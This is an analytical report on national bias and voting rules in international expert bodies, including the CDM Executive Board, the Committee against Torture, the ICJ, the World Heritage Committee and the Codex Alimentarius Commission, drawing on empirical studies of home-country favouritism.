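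### Whether consensus filters bias or gives every nominee a veto

Defenders of consensus argue that it forces a partisan member to persuade people who do not share her government's interests, as Carraro's interviews on the human rights committees suggested. The pollutants committee's discussion of endosulfan in 2010 provides some support for this. Three members wanted to recommend restricting the chemical instead of eliminating it, and New Zealand's member wanted elimination without exemptions. All four accepted elimination with exemptions after further discussion. Consensus also gives the majority a reason to answer objections it could otherwise ignore, and governments may be more willing to act on advice that their own experts accepted. An American observer warned in 2008 that abandoning consensus would leave governments without assurance that treaties reflected their concerns.

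But consensus limits bias only when the biased member needs the committee to act. A member who wants to add a false claim to a report must persuade her colleagues, but one who wants to prevent a listing can block it by remaining unconvinced. In the worked example, consensus would stop a reviewer from imposing a cut of 5.0 when everyone else wanted less, but it would also let her block every cut if she preferred the old cap. Consensus therefore gives the most protection against bias when doing nothing is harmless, and the least when delay makes the problem worse.

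Consensus can also turn a veto into a bargaining tool. In 2024 the committee recommended eliminating the pesticide chlorpyrifos with exemptions, although its drafter had reported that alternatives existed for every use. She had listed exemptions that some countries might request: rice, citrus and peanuts for China, locust control for India, cattle for Kenya, and public health uses for China and India. The final recommendation included all of these except public health. The members from Cameroon and Sierra Leone wanted exemptions for cotton and maize but did not get them. Better evidence may explain part of the difference, because China had submitted papers that Dawson praised as a basis for exemptions. The committee may also have conceded more to countries whose objections it feared more.

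Members can disagree without using a veto. Cameroon's member asked the committee to record his reservations about chlorpyrifos in the meeting report, and the committee then adopted the recommendation. Governments can see that an expert disagreed and judge the reasons, and the committee doesn't have to wait for the expert to change position. But this works only if the dissenting member is willing to stand aside, so it cannot replace a voting rule when a member refuses.

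The case for a veto is also weaker when a political body makes the final decision. In 2025 the conference listed all three chemicals the committee had recommended, but governments added exemptions the committee had not proposed. If one country's nominee blocks a recommendation, the other governments may never get to decide.

The endosulfan votes suggest that a two-thirds rule can let a committee overrule one or two determined objectors without losing its authority, but the 2025 meeting shows that the rule helps little if members are unwilling to call a vote. An automatic vote after a deadline would spare them from having to propose one. Whether consensus has limited bias better elsewhere can be partly measured, and some data are available from the Clean Development Mechanism's board, which also tried to decide by consensus ("Measured favouritism toward home countries and allies").

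For a numerical estimate, a committee can avoid some of this difficulty by publishing the median and full range of its members' figures. Members then don't have to agree on a single number, and one extreme figure has little effect on the median. The committee would still have to vote separately on what to do with the estimate, and a large enough group could block that decision.

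## Measured favouritism toward home countries and allies

Voting rules limit the harm that biased members can do. To find out how biased members are in practice, researchers have looked for home-country effects. They have to allow for the merits of each case, because a country with a seat may also submit better proposals. One of the most detailed studies of members serving in a personal capacity covers the Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism, whose decisions were worth a lot of money to particular countries.

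### The Clean Development Mechanism and its board

The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of industrialised countries. Its Clean Development Mechanism let them meet part of their limits by buying credits from projects in developing countries, such as wind farms. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project had kept out of the atmosphere. A project qualified only if it was "additional", meaning that emissions would have been higher without the mechanism. If a company would have built the wind farm anyway, the buyer of the credits could emit more without any matching cut elsewhere.

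Both the host country and the buyer could gain from a project that was not additional, while the harm fell on everyone affected by climate change. *What determines UN approval of greenhouse gas emission reduction projects* (Flues, Michaelowa and Michaelowa, 2009) gives the example of a €100 million wind farm that could earn credits worth €6 million a year. In extreme cases, such as some industrial gas projects, one year's credits were worth several times the initial investment. A Board member who let a weak project from home through could therefore do companies there a large favour with little visible harm to anyone else.

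The Board's ten members, each with an alternate, served two-year terms. Governments meeting under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the protocol's parent treaty, set the rules. Their *Decision 15/CP.7* (2001) required members to take a written oath and have no financial interest in any project or in the firms that audited projects. Members decided by consensus where possible and otherwise by a three-quarters majority. Alternates could join the debate but not vote. Because the Board held only two formal votes in its first seven years, Flues and colleagues treated a country as having a seat if its national was either a member or an alternate.

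The Board approved methodologies, which are the formulas and tests for working out how much a type of project cuts emissions. It also registered individual projects, which had to use an approved methodology. Some methodologies suited projects in many countries and others in very few. For example, only China, South Korea and Brazil could use one that covered nitrous oxide cuts at factories making adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon.

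Board members were usually national officials without the technical knowledge to check such calculations, so groups of experts advised them. The Methodology Panel published its advice on methodologies, but the Registration and Issuance Team advised on projects in confidence, and the Board discussed projects in private.

The default outcome also differed. A methodology needed the Board's approval, whereas a project's registration became final after eight weeks unless a government involved in it or at least three Board members requested a review. A member could therefore help a project from their home country just by persuading colleagues not to request one.

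### Seats on the board and the approval of methodologies

Flues and colleagues studied the 239 methodologies and 985 projects on which the Board had taken a decision by 31 October 2007. The Board had approved 45% of the methodologies and registered 94% of the projects that had reached a final decision. The researchers took Board members' nationalities from meeting minutes. They used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to test whether countries with a seat on the Board did better than expected from the quality of their proposals.

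The researchers measured the quality of methodologies by the Methodology Panel's advice to approve, change or reject each proposal. The Board's decision matched the panel's final advice in 215 of 218 cases. Once the researchers took that advice into account, a seat on the Board had no significant effect on the outcome. Taken alone, this result would suggest that officials with a national interest in the outcome had simply followed the experts.

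But the final advice may already have contained the bias. A Board member chaired the panel, and its independent members often complained about this. When the panel asked for changes, the proposal came back for another assessment, which gave interested governments and companies time to lobby. Flues and colleagues tested whether political factors, such as seats on the Board, helped to predict the panel's advice. Most of them did for the final advice but not for the initial advice, so the researchers considered the initial advice a better measure of quality.

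When the panel's initial advice is used as the measure, a host country's seat raised the predicted chance of approval by 22.6 percentage points for a proposal that was average in every other respect. A rough calculation from the study's coefficients suggests that a seat added about 20 points if the panel had first asked for changes, but only about one point if it had first advised rejection and almost nothing if it had first recommended approval. If this was favouritism, it mattered mainly in borderline cases.

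The estimate also depends on a small number of disagreements. The Board departed from the panel's initial advice in only 26 cases, and in 19 of them it was stricter than the panel. Countries with a seat may have gained mainly by avoiding this extra strictness, which would have been less noticeable than winning approval against expert advice.

When the regression also includes the buyer country's seat, the estimated host effect shrinks by about a quarter and its p-value rises from 0.01 to 0.13. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this strong if the factor made no difference, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Host and buyer countries tended to have seats in the same cases (the correlation was 0.71), so few cases can show which seat mattered. Some of the 22.6 points may be due to the buyer's seat, but the higher p-value does not mean that the host's seat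 was irrelevant.

Flues and colleagues also considered whether countries with seats were better at designing methodologies. If so, those countries should also have done well before joining the Board and after leaving it. The researchers found no significant advantage in either period, and the effect of a seat remained when they checked for lasting differences between countries. This is good evidence against a permanent difference in ability, but a country could still have learned what the Board wanted while its national was a member.

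Influence also appeared to come from sources other than nationality. Methodologies designed by international organisations, mainly the World Bank, had a 32.8-point advantage, even though the Bank had no seat. Flues and colleagues attributed this to lobbying power and contacts, but the Bank's staff may also have been better at answering the panel's requests for changes. Private consultancies, by contrast, gained nothing from having a compatriot on the Board.

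### Seats on the board and the registration of projects

Because the expert advice on projects was secret, Flues and colleagues had to grade the projects themselves. One of the three, a member of the Registration and Issuance Team, applied the team's criteria to the design documents of all 985 projects. He marked each from one to five on whether its claim to be additional was credible and whether it had applied its methodology correctly. He was well qualified, but he may have known which projects the Board had turned down. If that knowledge influenced his marks, the study would overstate the importance of quality and probably understate that of a seat.

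A buyer country's seat on the Board raised the predicted chance of registration by about 5.4 percentage points. This is smaller than the figure for methodologies, partly because the Board rejected only 5.8% of projects, so the chance of registration had little room to rise. The effect fell to 0.9 points when the researchers added economic factors, including project size and the buyer's need for credits, but remained statistically significant. The table gives the results for both types of decision. Effects without a p-value are significant at the 5% level.

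| Decision and model | Host country's seat | Buyer country's seat |
|---|---|---|
| Methodologies, each seat separately | +22.6 points | Positive, p = 0.12 |
| Methodologies, both seats together | Positive, p = 0.13 | Positive, p = 0.59 |
| Methodologies, both seats, using the panel's final advice | Positive, p = 0.17 | Positive, p = 0.63 |
| Projects, each seat separately | +3.7 points | +5.4 points |
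| Projects, both seats together | None, p = 0.99 | Positive |
| Projects, each seat separately, with economic factors | +0.3 points, p = 0.21 | +0.9 points |

The Board registered all 29 projects from which the World Bank bought credits and all 15 whose host country had an alternate on the Board. Flues and colleagues could not include these groups in their regressions because they contained no failures to compare with the successes. Chance could explain both records. If every project had a 94% chance of registration, all 15 would be registered about 41% of the time and all 29 about 18% of the time.

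Flues and colleagues expected more favouritism over projects than over methodologies, because outsiders could not see the expert advice on projects or hear the discussion. The evidence is mixed. The Board was much more lenient with projects, and the buyer's seat had a more consistent effect there. But the largest effect of a seat was on methodologies, where the advice was public, and they concluded that political factors were "not substantially stronger" in the secret process. The comparison is also a poor test of transparency, because one methodology can determine the prospects of a whole group of projects. Governments therefore had more reason to fight over methodologies, which could have offset any restraining effect of publicity.

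Quality remained the strongest influence on both types of decision, and Flues and colleagues thought the system worked "rather well". For comparison, they cited earlier research on the World Bank's board, where directors represent governments. In that research, a seat on the board roughly doubled a country's loans from the Bank's main lending arm. The two figures measure different things, so they do not prove that independent experts are less biased than government representatives.

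### Board members' other jobs and the code of conduct

The ban on financial interests did not stop members from working for governments that bought, sold or approved credits. In the CDM Executive Board's *Conflict of interest declarations*, Pedro Martins Barata reported that he represented Portugal in negotiations on carbon markets and helped manage the Portuguese Carbon Fund, including its assessment of projects. He owned no company shares, so he satisfied the rule, although his employer had an interest in the supply of credits.

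Another member, Martin Hession, was an Irish citizen who worked for the British energy department, which approved projects on the United Kingdom's behalf. Both men made their declarations after the period covered by the study's data, but Hession's case shows a weakness in measuring bias by nationality. That method would test whether he favoured Ireland, although his job gave him more reason to favour the United Kingdom. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller.

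Members rarely acknowledged conflicts of interest in the Board's early years. Only four of the first 47 meeting reports noted one, according to *Code of Conduct*, a newsletter article by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. The group also cited an April 2009 New York Times report that some members aggressively promoted projects that benefited their home countries.

The Board adopted its first code of conduct the following month. Under it, members were to use "personal discretion" in deciding whether they had a conflict of interest, a term that Carbon Market Watch's *Who has a conflict of interest in the HFC-23 case?* (2010) criticised the code for not defining. Version two, the CDM Executive Board's *Code of Conduct* (2012), defined it to include any professional interest that could seriously impair a member's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. This could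 easily cover a job managing a government's carbon fund, but each member still decided whether it did and how to respond, such as by staying silent or leaving the room.

Disclosure improved more than recusal did. The Kyoto Protocol's parties told members to publish their CVs and statements on conflicts of interest. Carbon Market Watch's *More than half of Board members do not take transparency seriously* reported that at first only five of nine members and two of ten alternates published a CV. Much later, the CDM Executive Board's *Conflict of Interest (EB119)* recorded members' declarations for each item on a meeting's agenda. Such records at least let colleagues and outsiders see when a member has a stake in a particular decision.

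States nevertheless kept choosing officials with closely related jobs. Tosi Mpanu-Mpanu, who joined the Board in 2011, ran the office that approved projects for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Carbon Market Watch's *The CDM Executive Board 2011*. He also chaired the African Group in the UN climate negotiations. He had to promote African governments' interests in the negotiations and disregard them on the Board, even though both dealt with carbon markets.

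Flues and colleagues examined only decisions made before the first code, when the board had a duty of independence but few rules to enforce it. Their results therefore cannot show whether the later rules reduced favouritism.

### Friends of the United States before the Committee against Torture

The Committee against Torture has stricter rules, which bar members from taking part in reviews of their own countries. Its reports have no direct financial value, but a harsh one can damage a government's reputation. Two studies have looked for bias in these reports, and one of them tested for bias towards countries politically close to the United States.

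The reports have a fixed structure, with positive points and points of concern listed in separate sections. For *When the targets are members and donors*, Kahn-Nisser (2018) used a computer program to count the items in each section of reports published between 2002 and 2017, and the counts matched a manual check of 114 documents. The main measure was the ratio of positive points to concerns, so a higher ratio meant a milder report. Kahn-Nisser compared this ratio with how often each country voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly.

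In all six of the study's statistical models, countries that voted more often with the United States received milder reports, but the evidence in each model is fairly weak. Judging by the published estimates and their margins of error, two of the results are statistically significant at the usual 5% level and the other four only at the 10% level.

The size of the effect is hard to express simply. Kahn-Nisser compared a country that votes with the United States 81.5% of the time with one that does so 4% of the time. In one model, the first country's ratio of positive points to concerns would be about 0.27 higher. If the second country received ten concerns for every positive point, the first would receive fewer than three. Kahn-Nisser put the difference at about 35 concerns per positive point, but the model gives that figure only if the second country receives nearly 40. Another model covered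 only the number of concerns. On the standard reading of such a model, countries that voted with the United States ten percentage points more often received about a third fewer concerns.

These figures are less reliable because the program recorded zero positive points and zero concerns for every year in which a country had no report. Most of the 3,069 country-years must have had no report, because the average was only 1.4 concerns. The estimates may therefore partly reflect whether the committee reviewed a country at all, not just how mildly it treated that country. A model based on 93 hand-counted reports avoids this problem and gives a similar result, but it does not control for how badly each government treated its people.

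Kahn-Nisser attributes the favouritism toward US allies to concerns about funding. The United States is the UN's largest funder and has withheld funds from UN bodies or left them over their treatment of its allies. The UN human rights office, which supports the committees, is short of funds, so experts or staff might hesitate to offend a US ally. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on unpaid experts caring about the office's budget, and the study has no direct evidence that any of them softened a report for this reason.

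A shared outlook could produce the same pattern. Governments that vote with the United States may have laws and institutions that the committee's members find familiar, or may answer questions as the members expect. Kahn-Nisser partly controlled for this by including each country's level of democracy and its general position in UN votes. The models did not include the members' own nationalities or political views, so they cannot separate the influence of American money from that of particular members.

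A third possibility is that friends of the United States torture less. The study included a standard measure of state repression to rule this out, but in three models more repressive countries received milder reports. This casts some doubt on the ratio as a measure of how severely the committee judged a country. Perhaps the committee praised repressive governments for new laws, or had less information about their prisons.

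Not every type of friendship with the United States was consistently linked to milder reports. A non-aggression treaty was linked to them in the small hand-counted sample, but in none of the other models that tested it. Kahn-Nisser warned against treating any of the results as proof of causation. foraus mentions the finding as a reason for caution, but also notes that independent experts are widely considered more accurate than human rights bodies made up of states ("State representatives who decide on independent advice").

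### Length of service and reports on members' home countries

The other study of the committee, *Experts' active representation in the UN treaty bodies*, found that the committee's reports are less critical of the home countries of long-serving members. Earlier research had found that experts whom an international organisation selects and pays become more independent of governments the longer they serve. The study argued that other methods of appointment, such as the committee's, could reverse this effect, which would explain its finding.

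The study interprets this as a move from "passive" representation, in which a representative merely comes from a country, to "active" representation, in which they also advance its interests. Interviews supported this interpretation, so the study is more informative about motives than one based on counts alone.

Such a study necessarily has few cases to work with. Only ten countries have a national on the committee at any time, and each is due to report every four years. Even if every government reported on time, the committee would review only two or three members' home countries a year. A few unusually mild reports could therefore greatly affect the result.

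Because of the recusal rule, active representation must also work through the member's colleagues. They may spare her country because they like her, have come to trust her or will need her support on other matters. A member who has served for ten years has had more time to build such relationships than a newcomer.

Long-serving members could look more biased even if no member's behaviour changes over time, because a member serves for a long time only if her government keeps nominating her. Governments may drop experts whose presence on the committee does not benefit them and keep those who bring them milder treatment. Following the same members over several terms would help to separate this selection effect from a change in behaviour.

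The home country may also have changed. A government with a national on the committee for many years could learn to write a convincing report, or improve its prisons because the subject gets more attention at home. Of these two changes, only better treatment of prisoners would justify milder criticism.

### Judges on the International Court of Justice

Individual bias is easier to see in international courts. Judges on the International Court of Justice vote publicly and may sit in cases involving their own countries. A state that has no judge of its nationality on the court can appoint one for its case. All the judges in a case hear the same arguments, so researchers can compare a judge's vote with her colleagues' votes without assessing the quality of the case themselves.

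Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found strong evidence that judges favoured the states that appointed them. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, found the same in cases from 2005 to 2016. If judges favour their own countries even though they swear to be impartial and anyone can look up their votes, part-time experts who make decisions in private probably do too.

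The comparison has limits. A state that appoints a judge for a single case can look for a lawyer who already agrees with it, so the bias is stronger than it would be among members elected by many states for a fixed term. A national judge may also understand her country's law better than her colleagues do.

Posner and de Figueiredo also found strong evidence that judges favoured states with similar levels of wealth to their own, and weaker evidence that they favoured states with similar political systems or cultures. They found little or no evidence that judges followed regional or military alignments. This pattern suggests shared outlook rather than instruction, because a government that instructed its judge would be more likely to seek help for a military ally than for a country with a similar income.

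In *Decision Making on the World Court*, Dyevre (2025) placed judges on a scale based on their disagreements up to January 2023, then compared their positions with those of their home states in the UN General Assembly. The judges divided along similar lines to their governments. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, because a judge can share her government's view of the world without favouring its allies in a particular case. It also suggests that choosing judges from different countries brings their governments' political divisions into the court, even when no judge takes instructions from a government.

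### Instruction, loyalty, shared outlook and better information

A home-country effect can have at least four causes. A member's government may instruct her. She may favour her country without being asked, out of loyalty or in the hope of promotion. She may share an outlook with people at home and sincerely judge their case to be stronger. Or she may have better information and use it to correct her colleagues' mistakes about her country or to help its companies prepare applications.

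The first two breach a member's duties, while the third is a bias she may not notice. Information can improve a decision. If a Board member from Brazil explains that an outside expert has misread Brazilian electricity prices, and the project is additional, approving it is correct. The decision would still count towards the home-country effect in the statistics.

The Clean Development Mechanism study can rule out one version of the information explanation. Seats did not predict the panel's initial advice, so proposals from countries with seats do not seem to have been better when they first arrived. But if a member then told companies at home how to satisfy the panel, their revised proposals could have become better than their rivals'. Either this or lobbying would account for the advantage in borderline cases, the lack of any advantage before or after a country's time on the Board, and the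 link between seats and the panel's final advice.

Shared outlook explains the Board's behaviour less well. A member's general views on climate policy should benefit similar countries as much as her own. Those views probably do not change when she joins or leaves the Board, but they would affect its decisions only while she served, so the timing of the effect does not rule out this explanation.

Loyalty to a home country cannot be the main cause of the link between friendship with the United States and milder reports on torture, because most of the countries that benefited had no national on the committee. Funding and shared outlook remain possible explanations. Telling them apart would require one to change without the other, for example if the United States sharply cut its contribution while the committee's membership stayed the same.

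None of these studies can separate instruction from loyalty, because both lead to the same vote. Research on the European Court of Human Rights comes closer. Favouritism there fell after terms became non-renewable, which suggests that some of it came from concern about keeping the job rather than patriotism ("Rules that are meant to protect experts after appointment").

The choice of remedy depends on the cause of the favouritism. Where recusal is possible, it guards against instruction, loyalty and shared outlook, but it also removes the member who knows most about the country. A body can still use her knowledge by letting her answer questions in writing or in an open meeting before she leaves. For shared outlook, the better remedy is to choose members from countries with different interests and political systems.

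Researchers could separate favouritism from better information by checking how decisions turned out. The Clean Development Mechanism required auditors to verify how much each project cut emissions. Projects that members rescued should have delivered the promised cuts about as often as others if members had used superior knowledge to pick good ones, and less often if members had protected weak ones. This test would not show whether a project was additional, since a wind farm that would have been built without the mechanism's support can still produce as much electricity as its owners predicted.

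## State representatives who decide on independent advice

An instructed representative has no duty to set national interests aside, so evidence that he favours his own country would show only that he is doing his job. His effect on technical decisions is easier to judge where independent experts publish their advice first and governments then decide whether to follow it. The ICAO Council decides on aviation standards this way. Advice and decisions can be compared more closely in the records of two other political bodies, the World Heritage Committee and the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards.

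### How a site joins the World Heritage List

A country that wants a site on the World Heritage List submits a dossier arguing that the site has "outstanding universal value". The site must meet at least one of ten criteria, be authentic or intact, and be properly protected. Two outside organisations assess the nominations, the International Council on Monuments and Sites (ICOMOS) for cultural sites and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) for natural ones. They study the dossier, inspect the site, consult specialists and discuss the results in a panel. The ICOMOS panel met for nine days in November 2025 to consider 26 cultural and mixed nominations (ICOMOS, 2026).

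Several weeks before the committee meets, the experts publish one of four recommendations for each site:

- Inscription: the site meets the requirements and should join the List.
- Referral: the site's value is clear, but the country should fix minor problems and return within three years.
- Deferral: the case for the site's value or its protection is inadequate. The country must revise the nomination substantially, and the experts then start again with a new inspection, which takes at least two years.
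- Rejection: the country has not shown that the site has outstanding universal value. If the committee agrees, the country may not nominate it again.

The committee has 21 member states, elected for four years, and chooses from the same four options. The World Heritage Convention requires a two-thirds majority, but members nearly always decide by consensus. Delegations can vote on their own countries' sites but are not allowed to argue for them. States must, under the convention, send people qualified in heritage, but the head of a delegation is usually the country's ambassador to UNESCO, the UN agency that hosts the convention.

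### Advice and decisions from 2003 to 2012

*The politicization of UNESCO World Heritage decision making* (Bertacchini, Liuzza and colleagues, 2016) compares the experts' advice with the committee's decisions on 290 nominations.

| Experts' advice | Inscribed | Referred | Deferred | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inscription | 154 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 159 |
| Referral | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 31 |
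| Deferral | 33 | 19 | 27 | 1 | 80 |
| Rejection | 1 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| All | 213 | 29 | 39 | 9 | 290 |

The committee almost always agreed when the experts recommended inscribing a site on the List, doing so for 154 of 159 sites. But it also inscribed 25 of the 31 sites for which they advised referral and 33 of the 80 for which they advised deferral. Overall, it was more generous than the experts in 89 of the 131 cases where it could have been, and stricter in only seven cases, three of which concerned Israel.

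Ordinary disagreement about heritage would probably have produced more downgrades. The experts may have been too strict, since the committee had long encouraged them to be. That would explain some of the upgrades, but a committee that consistently applied a lower standard should still treat similar sites alike, whichever country nominated them. Bertacchini and colleagues therefore tested whether a country's circumstances helped predict an upgrade after accounting for the experts' advice.

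A seat on the committee raised a country's chance of an upgrade by about 15 percentage points, but the evidence for this is weak. The result was significant only at the 10% level and disappeared when the researchers let the effect of delegation size vary with the type of advice. A seat had no significant effect on whether the committee inscribed a site. The 15-point estimate is smaller than the 22.6 points for methodologies on the Clean Development Mechanism's independent board ("Measured favouritism toward home countries and allies"). The two figures concern very different decisions, but they do not support the idea that state representatives necessarily show a larger home-country effect than independent experts.

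The effect is modest partly because countries without a seat can also lobby. They attend as observers, and much of the bargaining takes place outside the formal meeting. Bertacchini and colleagues used the size of a country's delegation as a rough measure of this informal influence. Each extra delegate raised the chance of inscription by only about one percentage point on average, but the effect was larger when the experts had advised referral or deferral. If a country sent five or more delegates, advice to refer its site no longer significantly reduced the chance of inscription.

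Countries may send larger delegations partly because they expect to succeed, since they know the experts' advice before they travel. Those whose sites were recommended for inscription did send more people, perhaps to celebrate, which makes the average effect of delegation size hard to interpret. Expected success is a less convincing explanation for the results among sites with unfavourable advice, unless governments could also predict which of those sites the committee would inscribe anyway.

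Cultural sites were about 30 percentage points more likely than natural sites to receive an upgrade. The criteria for cultural value are more subjective, which leaves more room for honest disagreement and political pressure. Countries that depended heavily on tourism also did better, and they had more to gain from a listing.

The researchers then examined 1,790 statements in which committee members took a position on a nomination. Members were more likely to support countries that voted as they did in the UN General Assembly. In some models, they were also more likely to seek an upgrade for countries they traded heavily with. They were less likely to support countries that shared their language, and about nine percentage points less likely to seek an upgrade for a country in their own regional group. Bertacchini and colleagues suggested that neighbours with similar sites compete for recognition.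 Former colonial powers tended to support their former colonies, which often nominate places connected with the colonial period.

These statements are imperfect substitutes for votes, because members stayed silent on many nominations and delegates may speak only to announce a deal they have already made. When the experts advised rejection, members made an average of 12.8 statements on the sites they upgraded and 2.5 on those they did not. Members mostly used public debate to build or display support for overruling the experts.

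The experts' advice showed little sign of politics. Of the political and economic factors that Bertacchini and colleagues tested, only income per person predicted the experts' recommendations, which were better for richer countries. Those countries can spend more on conservation and on preparing a dossier. A committee of governments could reasonably correct for this by giving poorer countries more time or help. But a country's income had no significant effect on its chance of an upgrade, so the committee does not seem to have used its discretion this way.

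### The fall in concordance since the mid-2000s

Patry and Jiang (2025), in *Measuring Divergence*, followed the committee over a longer period, from 2005 to 2024. Marc Patry had worked for the convention's secretariat for 11 years. Their measure, the concordance factor, covers only sites for which the experts did not advise inscription. It gives each recommendation and decision a value: 1 for inscription, 2 for referral, 3 for deferral and 4 for rejection. Moving a site from deferral to inscription is thus an upgrade of two steps. The formula compares the average upgrade at a session with the largest average upgrade possible:

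Concordance = 1 − (average upgrade ÷ maximum average upgrade)

A result of 100% means that the committee made no net upgrades, and 0% means that it inscribed everything.

The 2010 session in Brasília had 16 such sites. The values of the experts' recommendations add up to 45.5 and those of the committee's decisions to 28, so the committee upgraded the sites by 17.5 steps in total, an average of 17.5/16, or 1.09. The half comes from a site in Sri Lanka with both cultural and natural value, for which one organisation advised referral and the other deferral. If the committee had inscribed all 16 sites, its decisions would have added up to 16, so the maximum average upgrade was 29.5/16, or 1.84. Concordance was therefore 1 − 1.09/1.84, or about 41%. The committee inscribed nine of the 16 sites and followed the advice on only three.

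Patry and Jiang found that concordance fell from around 60% in the mid-2000s to around 25% in recent sessions. Applying their formula to Bertacchini and colleagues' table gives about 51% for 2003 to 2012, which fits this decline.

The measure can overstate how often the committee departs from expert advice, because it leaves out sites recommended for inscription. These make up more than half of the nominations in Bertacchini and colleagues' data and include nearly all the easy agreements. Concordance of 25% therefore does not mean that the committee follows its experts a quarter of the time. Across all 290 nominations, the decision matched the advice exactly in 194 cases, or 67%.

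The formula also treats every step as equal, although moving a site from rejection to deferral matters more to a country than moving it from deferral to referral, because rejection ends the nomination for good. A committee that inscribes one of two deferred sites and leaves the other deferred gets the same score as one that moves both up to referral, although only the first has put a site on the List against advice. Withdrawals also distort the result, because countries can often withdraw a nomination when they learn that the experts want to reject it, which removes from the data cases in which the committee might have upheld the advice.

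Finally, concordance would fall if the experts became stricter while the committee kept the same standard. Patry and Jiang did not test this, but other evidence points to a change in the committee. Brumann (2022), in *Capturing the Supra-State*, describes a new pattern that began at the Brasília session, in which a majority dismissed objections from the experts and a minority of members. In the following years, more lenient countries replaced most of the strict ones on the committee.

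By the 2021 session, the committee had almost stopped refusing nominations. It inscribed 20 sites on the experts' advice and 14 against it, and postponed only one, from Mongolia, which promised to return with a stronger case. On these counts, concordance was about 5%.

Four of the 14 sites inscribed against advice belonged to committee members, a larger share than the one in nine treaty states that can serve at any time. But Brumann found that observers were no less likely to benefit from deals. Home-country effects are therefore an unreliable way to judge a political body. If members approve nearly everything, having a seat gives a country little advantage, and the measured effect is small even though national interest determines almost every outcome.

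At its latest session, in Busan in July 2026, the committee added 25 sites, all by consensus, according to ArtDependence's *UNESCO World Heritage* (2026). Consensus shows that the states agreed with one another, but they could still have disagreed with the experts on any of the sites. The committee also put six sites on its list of World Heritage in Danger, which many governments resist because they regard it as a public reprimand. In 2021 it had refused to add any of the seven sites that the experts proposed for that list.

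Overruling the experts probably harms the sites. According to a World Wide Fund for Nature report cited by Patry and Jiang, sites listed against IUCN's advice tend to have a worse conservation outlook than others. The experts often object to weak protection, so we would expect a worse outlook if their objections were sound. The pattern does not prove that listing made the sites worse off, but a country has less reason to fix the problems once its site is listed.

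### Food standards and the ractopamine vote

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) created the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963. Under Codex working principles, expert bodies assess risks, and the Commission and its committees of government delegates decide how to manage them. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a group of independent scientists, assesses the risks from veterinary drug residues in meat.

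Codex standards are voluntary, but they affect trade disputes. Under World Trade Organization rules, a national food safety measure is presumed lawful if it follows a Codex standard. A country with a stricter rule may have to justify it scientifically.

Ractopamine is a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow more muscle and less fat. JECFA concluded in 2004 that a person could safely consume up to one microgram per kilogram of body weight every day. It confirmed this in 2006 and studied new data from China in 2010. It recommended limits including 10 micrograms per kilogram for muscle, 40 for liver and 90 for kidney. A 60-kilogram adult would have to eat six kilograms of muscle meat containing ractopamine at the limit every day to reach the safe maximum. JECFA estimated that people eating a more realistic diet that included organs would consume about half the maximum.

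The Commission's official report for 2011, part of which the University of Reading (2011) reproduces, records several reasons delegations gave for their positions. Supporters argued that JECFA had reviewed ractopamine three times and that rejecting its advice for non-scientific reasons would set a bad precedent. The United States added that no country would have to permit the drug. Opponents raised three kinds of objection, only some of which concerned the scientists' conclusions.

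China was worried about residues in lungs and other organs, which people there commonly eat. JECFA replied that lung usually replaces other meat in a meal, so the higher residues in lung did not indicate a health concern. The European Union relied on its own food safety authority, which had criticised JECFA's data and methods in 2009. JECFA's secretariat pointed out that the European authority had reviewed the published assessment, not the original data.

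Many countries also opposed giving healthy animals drugs just to make them grow. Since 1996, the EU had banned these drugs and imports of meat from animals treated with them. A paper published by the American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which represents US interests there, argued that the EU had first objected because of its own law and only later looked for a scientific reason. The United States was not a neutral observer, because it wanted to sell this meat, but the sequence is plausible. A delegation that must defend its government's ban has an incentive to present a policy preference as a scientific doubt, especially in a body that claims to base its decisions on science.

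Trade interests divided the delegations too. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the result a big win for the United States, Brazil and Canada, which export meat. China and the EU together produced about 70% of the world's pork, and their delegations argued that a standard without their support would damage the Commission's credibility.

In 2011 delegations voted 68 to 59 against holding a vote on the limits, according to the notes to Alemanno and Capodieci's *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (2012). A year later, Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for it to be secret. The US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records votes of 92 to 41 for a secret ballot, 68 to 64 for proceeding with the vote, and 69 to 67 for adopting the limits. The last vote would have been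 tied if one delegation had changed sides. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) confirms that result and adds that seven members abstained.

The Commission therefore followed the independent advice, but only just. It did so after two years of deadlock and by a vote, although it usually decides by consensus. A political body can also defeat advice by delaying a decision without ever rejecting it. At the same meeting, limits for a hormone that increases milk production were still waiting for adoption after 17 years.

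Some delegations also tried to prevent the scientists from giving advice. In 2012, the EU and others opposed asking JECFA to assess zilpaterol, another growth promoter, because the EU would block any standard, so the work would be wasted. The United States objected to judging a drug before anyone had assessed it. FAO's lawyer advised that drugs meeting the criteria normally went forward, and the Commission then put zilpaterol on the list.

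JECFA later found no evidence that zilpaterol residues within its proposed limits would harm consumers. Leprêtre (2024) reports that the Commission accepted the assessment almost unanimously in November 2023, although Thailand and others wanted it to cover more of the organs that people eat. Delegations then voted 86 to 51 to advance the limits and 88 to 49 to adopt them. This vote separates facts from policy more clearly than the ractopamine vote did, because most of the 49 opponents must have accepted the scientists' findings and opposed the limits for other reasons, such as their own bans, their trade or their consumers' habits.

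### The case for instructed representatives

The vote on zilpaterol supports the strongest argument for letting governments decide. JECFA can estimate how much of a drug is safe to eat, but it cannot determine whether farmers should give drugs to healthy animals to produce leaner meat, how much consumers' dislike of the practice should count, or whether cheaper food justifies it. People who agree on every measurement can disagree about these questions, and toxicologists have no better claim than anyone else to settle them.

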